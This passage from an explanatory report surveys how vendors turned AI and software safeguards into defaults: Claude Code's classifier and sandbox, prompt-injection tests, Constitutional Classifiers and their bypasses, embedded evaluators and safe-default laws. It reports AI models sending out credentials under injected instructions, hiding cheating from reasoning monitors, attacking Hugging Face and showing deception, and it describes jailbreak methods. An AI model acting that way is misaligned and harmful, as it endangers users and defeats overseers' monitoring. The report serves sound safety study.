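In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks for actions that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed at systems outside the user's own. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the classifier's server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

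Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode causes harm overall.

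Trajectory Labs, a third party, ran 720 prompt injection attempts for Anthropic on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with both auto mode and permission prompts off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the test shows little about how much auto mode's classifier adds.

In the same test, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex with its own automatic reviewer. By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user rather than to the reviewer, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly afterwards. The test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension.

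Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, also wrote synthetic attacks to test the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

The evidence supports auto mode as a replacement for prompts that most people barely read, and even more clearly for sessions with no checks. The evidence is weaker for a careful developer who reads every command. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, since auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption. Auto mode users at companies submitted about 25% more code changes for review, although this may be because keen users adopted it first.

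### The sandbox that stays off

Isolation reduces approval fatigue by making fewer permission prompts necessary. If a command can't damage anything outside the project folder or connect to the internet, the user has less reason to inspect it. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a developer could give each remaining prompt more attention.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presented the sandbox as a way to make Claude Code both safer and more independent. The sandbox limits access to both files and the network. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one that could change any file on the computer might weaken its own restrictions.

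In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a reviewer that checks whether actions match the user's wishes had nothing unusual to notice. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would work in such a case. Auto mode has since gained a rule against sending secrets out, but the rule still depends on a model recognising what is happening.

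Anthropic's March 2026 post calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability. Its documentation from October describes other obstacles. The sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, and on Linux it needs extra software. It also covers only the commands Claude runs, not Claude's built-in file tools or the local tool servers it connects to. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default, though companies can set Claude Code to close instead.

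These reasons justify making exceptions easy, but they don't fully justify leaving the sandbox off for everyone. A coding agent can start with limits on files and network access, as Codex does, including on Windows. Anthropic isolates Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) because it doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge technical commands. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that professionals rarely stop a dangerous command either.

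Claude Code's sandbox is still not on by default after more than a year. Auto mode came out five months after the sandbox but became the default first. It removed interruptions without requiring users to configure anything, whereas the sandbox can break tools they rely on.

A sandbox can't protect everything an agent needs for its job. McKerchar notes that an agent with legitimate access to both secrets and the internet can still leak them. An email assistant is the hardest case because its main tasks are reading strangers' messages and sending replies. Sandboxes can also have bugs. Anthropic repaired Cowork's network filter after an outside researcher showed that files could still get out of the sandbox.

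Prompt injection has had a name for more than four years, but it isn't an example of this lag because vendors have no complete remedy to turn on. Nobody has found a way to make a model reliably ignore every instruction hidden in the text it reads. CaMeL comes closer to a remedy because it can guarantee that untrusted text won't add actions to an agent's plan. But agents complete fewer tasks with it, and as of May 2026 no mainstream agent offered it even as an option.

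## Safeguards that frontier AI developers run themselves, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually run them on their own servers, so they can change a safeguard for every user at once. They don't have to wait for anyone to update software or replace an old machine. Anthropic published a filter designed to block help with weapons of mass destruction in January 2025 and turned it on with Claude Opus 4 that May. Developers took years to turn on other safeguards, even though they controlled the servers.

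Developers use "safeguard" for both promises and working software. A written commitment is only a promise. Staff normally follow a regular practice but could skip it under pressure. A control blocks the next step until a check has taken place, as when a server withholds an answer that a filter has rejected.

### How the weapons filter works

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that the model fails to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, so it could guide someone without expertise through a long process. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a defence that uses separate models, called classifiers, to watch the conversation:

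1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model writes sample questions and answers for both lists. Software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques.
3. Anthropic trains one classifier to judge questions and another to judge answers.
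4. In use, the first classifier checks the request. The second scores the answer while the model is writing it and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One apparent success turned out to exploit a server bug that let some text through after the classifier had triggered.

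The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version increased refusals of real requests by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, so quoting them alongside the 0.38-point figure makes the later version look better tested than it was.

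### Four months from publication to default

Anthropic never offered the classifiers to customers as an option, so the lag is zero by the usual measure, or about four months if counted from publication. PyTorch took two years and three months to make restricted loading its default, partly because its users, unlike Anthropic's customers, had to change how they saved and opened files.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stronger protections once its models became dangerous enough. For weapons, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use them. Anthropic took twenty months to turn that written commitment into a working control.

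Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it turned the protections on so that it could test and improve them before they became necessary. By contrast, most of the vendors described so far changed a default only after a damaging attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had got past the earlier design by scattering a forbidden question through a long text, or by having the model answer in metaphors that looked harmless on their own. A new "exchange" classifier makes both tricks harder by reading the question and answer together. It uses 50% more compute, although the classifiers as a whole came to use much less.

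To reduce computation, Anthropic added a simpler check that runs before the full classifier. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

The table compares the four designs. A serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

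| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in overhead. If the earlier design had the 23.7% overhead from 2025, the newest one would add less than 1%.

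Most of the reduction in refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design already had a rate of only 0.073%. The new design refuses slightly more than the two designs it replaced.

The bypass counts are also small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses, and at the rate of the two-stage design without a probe, about 1.7. Finding one suggests an improvement on the earlier design, but chance could easily explain the difference from the two-stage design without a probe. The designs tested also protected different models. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

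### What the filter leaves out

Anthropic designed the protections only to stop long chains of detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not lookups of a single well-known fact. This narrow scope is one reason refusals are so rare. A filter for fraud or hacking would have to separate harmful requests from a much larger number of similar legitimate ones.

Ordinary users can't turn the classifiers off, so they are the stricter kind of enforced default. But Anthropic gives some users access to models without them.

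A thief who copied the model's weights could also run it without the classifiers. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security controls with Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying one terabyte of weights would take almost 28 hours, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.

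OpenAI uses a two-stage filter for biology, similar to Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that flags anything related to biology and a more compute-intensive one that then examines the flagged material. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak rather than for a topic.

OpenAI says that once it releases its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Companies that use the models may have to build their own filters. As with old software, copies already in use can therefore remain without newer protections.

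### Finding out who is a child

A developer has to know which users are minors to protect them. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and set a minimum age of 13, but didn't verify anyone's age. Italy's data protection authority cited the missing age check when it temporarily blocked the service in March 2023.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The controls are optional, and parents can set limits such as quiet hours only after they and their child link their accounts. In January 2026, two years and ten months after the Italian warning, OpenAI started to roll out a system that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT and applies teenage settings by default if the user seems to be under 18. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can remove these settings by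 proving their age.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. A mother had sued the company a year earlier over her 14-year-old son's death. The rule is simple, but it still depends on identifying minors.

Age estimates can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. In a hypothetical service where 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, a system that recognises 90% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults and miss 10 minors. A stricter setting would catch more minors but would require more adults to hand over a photo or identity document, which creates a privacy risk.

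These difficulties justify some delay in automatic age estimation, but they don't explain why parental controls took almost three years, since with parental controls families identify the child.

### Marking AI-made images

Developers mark AI-made images in two main ways. C2PA, a standard from a group of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record of where a file came from. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, makes changes to the image that people can't see but a detector can.

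The first full version of C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, was released in January 2022, and OpenAI began adding these records to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024. Google offered its SynthID watermark to some cloud customers in August 2023 and was using it on images from its consumer chatbot by February 2024, about five months later. Users of DALL-E 3 and the chatbot didn't have to turn these features on.

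Marking an image is of little use unless the mark survives and someone checks it. OpenAI warned from the start that most social media sites remove C2PA records and that taking a screenshot removes them too. SynthID is harder to remove, but people need access to its detector to check for it. Neither method marks images from other companies' tools or from downloaded models whose users have turned marking off. An unmarked image may therefore still be AI-made, and a developer can't fix that by changing its own defaults.

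Text watermarking has also raised commercial concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (2024) reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but hadn't released it. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. Microsoft had kept Office macros on for a similar reason.

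### Outside evaluators get inside

In a 2023 survey of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% already supported third-party audits of models (Schuett, Dreksler et al., *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*).

Some testing became regular practice. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, that it had given several outside groups early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. These groups included METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

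Testing a nearly finished model can miss serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026, which arose at a much earlier stage of development than such tests would have covered. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

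METR had already begun to get deeper access. In an early 2026 pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as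 customer data, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

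| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
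| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that appear inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

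Standards for access, reporting and funding are lacking, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also points out. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, when Anthropic was already giving METR more.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies commonly ask for this so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is repaired. The argument is weaker for a judgement about the company's overall risk, because that gives attackers little to use.

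### Can evaluators disagree with their hosts?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses.

Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic from doing anything, so embedded evaluation is not a control but a practice that depends on the company's consent. Still, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI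 research.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's main findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October.

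On 27 November a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the missing material. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to hand it over because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

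### The rule about written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in experiments at OpenAI that a model penalised during training for writing about cheating could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

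Google follows a similar policy but accidentally broke it. Its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much more honest. Google deserves credit for publishing the mistake, which is useful evidence for the advice. But the safeguard was a policy that engineers had to apply correctly in every training run. A stronger safeguard would prevent the software that calculates penalties from reading the reasoning, so a run with this mistake couldn't start.

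### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

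OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than a written promise, because the company gave up a planned product. The timing also made it easier to be strict, because no customer's software depended on the model and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

However, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and one case can't show whether its managers could have overruled the result. A model withheld from customers may also still be used inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate measures for this, such as isolating models during research and monitoring their internal use.

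### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored what 16 companies had disclosed, using a detailed guide based on eight promises from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

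A zero may mean that a company has poor security or that it has good security but doesn't discuss it. Companies have some reason to keep the details secret, so the weight-security scores probably understate what they do. The method works much better for promises to publish information, because a missing publication shows that the promise wasn't kept.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on a wider range of safety work, including measures they never promised. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. The index uses public documents and companies' own answers to a survey, so it has some of the same weaknesses.

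The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, scores only what a company discloses, so a company could score well by describing a bad practice in full. OpenAI scored zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data, although it had named broad sources such as public information and material from partners.

None of these scores distinguishes steps that staff usually take from steps they can't skip. Before its accident, Google would have received the same score for its policy on written reasoning as a company whose software enforced such a policy.

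## Laws and pledges on secure defaults, 2018 to 2027

A developer that drops a voluntary safety practice usually breaks no law, but governments do regulate the defaults of some products. California restricted shared factory passwords in a 2018 law, the United Kingdom has banned them since April 2024, and the European Union will require a secure default configuration in most connected products from December 2027. Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and let them choose their own safeguards.

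### Factory passwords

In October 2016 attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked cameras, recorders and routers to disrupt Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach. The malware, Mirai, had infected the devices by trying about 60 common factory logins.

California's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) required makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features that suit the device and the information it handles. If people can log in from outside the local network, the maker can meet the login part of this duty by giving every unit its own password or by making the user create a new login before using the device for the first time.

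According to the consultancy Pivot Point Security, some manufacturers concluded that the law required only a unique password. The consultancy disagrees, and the law's text supports its reading, because the password rule is subject to the general duty of reasonable security. But a manufacturer can easily check whether each device has its own password, whereas nobody can be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable.

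Only the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers can enforce the law, and customers can't sue under it. It doesn't set a penalty or require anyone to measure compliance, so its effect is hard to judge.

The UK started with a voluntary code of practice in 2018, passed an Act in 2022 and began enforcing it on 29 April 2024, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Regulatory Reflections*. The UK government's *Regulations* lists three security requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, and they must publish how to report a security flaw and how long they will provide updates. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) adds that resetting a device must not bring back a shared factory password. Users can still choose a weak password themselves.

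In a home full of smart devices, the consumer group Which? counted 2,684 attempts to guess weak passwords on five of the devices in one week, according to EM360Tech. That is about one attempt per device every 19 minutes.

ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It also found low awareness of the Act in parts of the UK market as the deadline approached. Which? called for strong enforcement. There is little public evidence of how many devices now comply.

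### The EU's rule on default settings

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products in a secure default configuration and let users restore it. The Act makes an exception for a tailor-made product if the business customer agrees to different terms. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

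The Act doesn't list secure settings. Each manufacturer has to assess the risks of its own product, with help from European standards. The Act also doesn't stop users from changing the settings afterwards, so it requires a safer default but not an enforced one.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Before this, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

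The reporting duty applies to products already on the market, but the duty to provide secure defaults applies to those products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. An insecure camera bought in 2026 can therefore stay in use with its old settings. The Act also leaves out most standalone cloud services and software that volunteers give away non-commercially. It probably wouldn't have changed the defaults for Amazon's storage buckets or Snowflake's logins.

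### The Secure by Design pledge

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched the voluntary Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software companies. Security Magazine's *CISA announces secure by design pledges from leading tech providers* (2024) reports that the companies promised measurable progress on seven goals within a year. One goal was to increase the use of multi-factor login, and others concerned default passwords and security patches.

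CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is voluntary and not legally binding, and it asks companies for "a good-faith effort". Companies that make measurable progress should publish how they did it, while CISA encourages the rest to explain privately what they tried and what went wrong. A company could therefore keep the pledge without changing any of its defaults.

CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the signatories' own accounts of what they did, with a disclaimer that CISA doesn't endorse the companies or their products. CISA credits the initiative with "tangible improvements" in how manufacturers develop software. But it's hard to separate the pledge's effect from that of other pressures. Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for new customers three months after signing, which was also soon after the thefts from its existing customers. Microsoft, another signatory, had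 begun the same change years before the pledge.

The two officials who helped lead the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025 during the Trump administration's cuts to the agency. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) described the initiative's future as "in limbo". The number of signatories still grew from about 300 when the two left to 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), which recommends the list to software buyers as a starting point for checking suppliers. Buyers can learn little from a signature alone, but it gives them a reason to ask for the progress report.

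### The EU AI Act: documents, tests and marks

The EU's AI Act places two levels of duty on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic level, which is mostly disclosure. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

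Article 55 of the EU AI Act additionally requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them against simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain "adequate" cybersecurity. It doesn't name a particular safeguard, such as a weapons filter. Until a formal European standard exists, providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice.

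These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026, weeks before enforcement began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

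According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September. The requests show that enforcement has begun, but they don't show whether the companies comply.

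The Act also requires providers to mark AI-made images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. This rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

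The marking rule lets providers choose the method, but the marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", a phrase that Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The feasibility condition may matter most for text. More than 180 organisations had signed the related code of practice by August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI signed, but 高 reports that it planned to extend its marks to text only as standards matured.

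### A ban that depends on safeguards

The July amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after it was adopted. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers more than apps designed to undress people in photographs. It also applies to a general image generator if three conditions hold:

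1. Someone could reasonably foresee that the system would produce such images, and users can get it to do so repeatedly.
2. Users don't need to make significant technical changes to the system.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct misuse.

A provider of a capable image generator therefore needs working safeguards to sell it legally in the EU, the closest that any AI rule described here comes to making a safeguard compulsory. The amendments suggest several safeguards, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but don't require any particular one. Safeguards should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

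The amendments delayed other parts of the Act. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU said this was because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their contact points for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026.

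High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer decides what its plan contains, but faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the plan, according to the California Legislature. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

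The law defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made summaries of risk assessments confidential when companies send them to the state for models used only internally (the California Legislature lists these changes).

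SB 53's narrower definition of an incident didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

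AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with the California law and a newer one in Illinois as laws built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to apply from January 2027, so no compliance record exists yet.

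The table compares how long each law gave companies to prepare.

| Rule | Adopted | Applies from | Time to prepare | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, connected devices | September 2018 | January 2020 | 15 months | Reasonable security, with a specific rule for passwords |
| UK, default passwords | December 2022 | April 2024 | 17 months | A particular safeguard |
| EU, secure default configuration | October 2024 | December 2027 | 38 months | A safe default, chosen by the manufacturer |
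| EU, general-purpose AI models | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 14 months, 26 before fines | Disclosure, plus risk management for the most capable models |
| EU, marking AI-made content | June 2024 | August 2026, older systems December 2026 | 26 or 30 months | Marks that software can detect |
| EU, ban on sexual images | July 2026 | December 2026 | 5 months | Effective safeguards, chosen by the provider |
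| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | A published plan and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | A published plan and incident reports |

These periods don't include the years before lawmakers acted. British manufacturers, for example, had more than five years after the voluntary code of 2018 to stop using shared passwords.

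Several proposals would go further. In September 2026, US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. California's Attorney General and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). A British bill introduced in November 2025, which isn't specifically about AI, would extend existing cybersecurity rules to more digital services and their suppliers, according to Chambers.

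### Should safe defaults be compulsory?

Supporters of mandates argue that buyers can't judge security. The European Commission makes this case for the Cyber Resilience Act in a text republished in Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* (2026), where it says that the risks of connected products are less apparent to many users than the products themselves. When two cameras look identical in a shop but only one has a shared factory password, the manufacturer of the safer one can't easily charge more for it.

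The second problem is that other people often bear the harm, and better labels wouldn't solve that. The security specialist Bruce Schneier made this argument to a US congressional committee in November 2016, a month after the attack on Dyn. The owners of the hijacked cameras had little reason to care, because their cameras still worked, and the manufacturers had already been paid. Schneier compared the result to pollution. Similarly, few of the American voters whose records leaked from a public storage bucket in 2017 had any say in how it was set up.

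CISA compares secure software to the car safety improvements of the 1960s, such as seat belts. This is an odd argument for a voluntary pledge, because a federal standard has required seat belts in new American cars since 1968.

Opponents reply that rules can reward paperwork. From 2022, the US government required its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office dropped this requirement in January 2026 and called the process "unproven and burdensome", Mondaq reports. It argued that the rule put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

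Rules can also become outdated. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and argued that regulation of a technology as young as AI had to be adaptable. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom warned that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

Small companies have fewer staff to handle compliance. The EU's July 2026 amendments weakened a duty to train staff about AI because it particularly burdened smaller companies. The AI Act also limits fines for small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two maximum amounts rather than the higher.

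These objections are strongest against rules about procedures and specific technologies. A law that had required login codes by text message in 2019 would now be protecting a method that Microsoft is abandoning. A ban on a known bad default stays useful longer, because a shared factory password will still be a bad idea when most people use passkeys. Such a ban also costs a small manufacturer relatively little, and an inspector can check compliance by buying two devices and comparing them.

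Most safeguards for frontier AI can't yet be tested so simply. Lawmakers can require a result, as the EU did for sexual images, but regulators then have to decide what counts as adequate. If they wait for detailed standards, the rules may arrive late, as they did for high-risk AI. Requiring a published plan is faster, but the public then depends on the developer to choose good safeguards and on the state to notice when the developer doesn't follow them.

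## What shortened the lag and when delay was justified

Few of the vendors described so far changed a default because a law required it. Without a legal requirement, vendors took from two months to about fifteen years to make an optional safeguard the default.

### Twenty safeguards compared

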